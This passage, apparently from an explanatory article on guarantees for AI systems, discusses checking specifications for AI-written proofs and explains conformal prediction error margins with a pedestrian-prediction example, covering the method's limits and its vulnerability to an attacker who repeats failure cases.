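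Proofs that take little effort to produce can help check a specification. A developer can ask an AI to find the most useless program that still satisfies it, and the copying program would quickly expose the gap in the zlib theorem. A person still has to recognise that the result is useless and decide what the specification was missing. Some decisions, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable, are not technical. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme is funding tools to help people write and audit them. An independent red team also tests the programme's cybersecurity projects every eight weeks, which would be unnecessary if a proof were enough to show that a system is secure.

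### A weaker guarantee from past data

Conformal prediction uses past cases to put an error margin around a model's predictions, without needing a world model or an analysis of the network.

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its developers collect 99 past cases that played no part in training and measure the error in each. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. The next prediction will then be within 0.8 metres of the truth with a probability of at least 90%. This holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the error at position

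$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

in the sorted list. The method works for any model of any size. A poor model simply gets a wide margin. One case can also be a complete test run of a whole system, scored by how close it came to an accident.

The guarantee is an average over cases. If one journey in ten takes place at night, the margin could be right on every daytime journey and wrong on every night-time one, and the 90% would still hold. Very small error rates require a lot of data, because the position in the formula must not exceed n. An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 past cases.

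The new case must also resemble the old ones, but using the system can make it different. A car that relies on the 0.8-metre margin may drive closer to pedestrians than the cars that collected the data, and people may move differently as a result.

An attacker can defeat the guarantee even though its proof is correct. The margin fails in 10% of cases, and an attacker who finds one of them can repeat it every time, which reduces coverage from 90% to zero. The low-compute smoothing certificate described earlier is open to the same attack because it also relies on calibration data.
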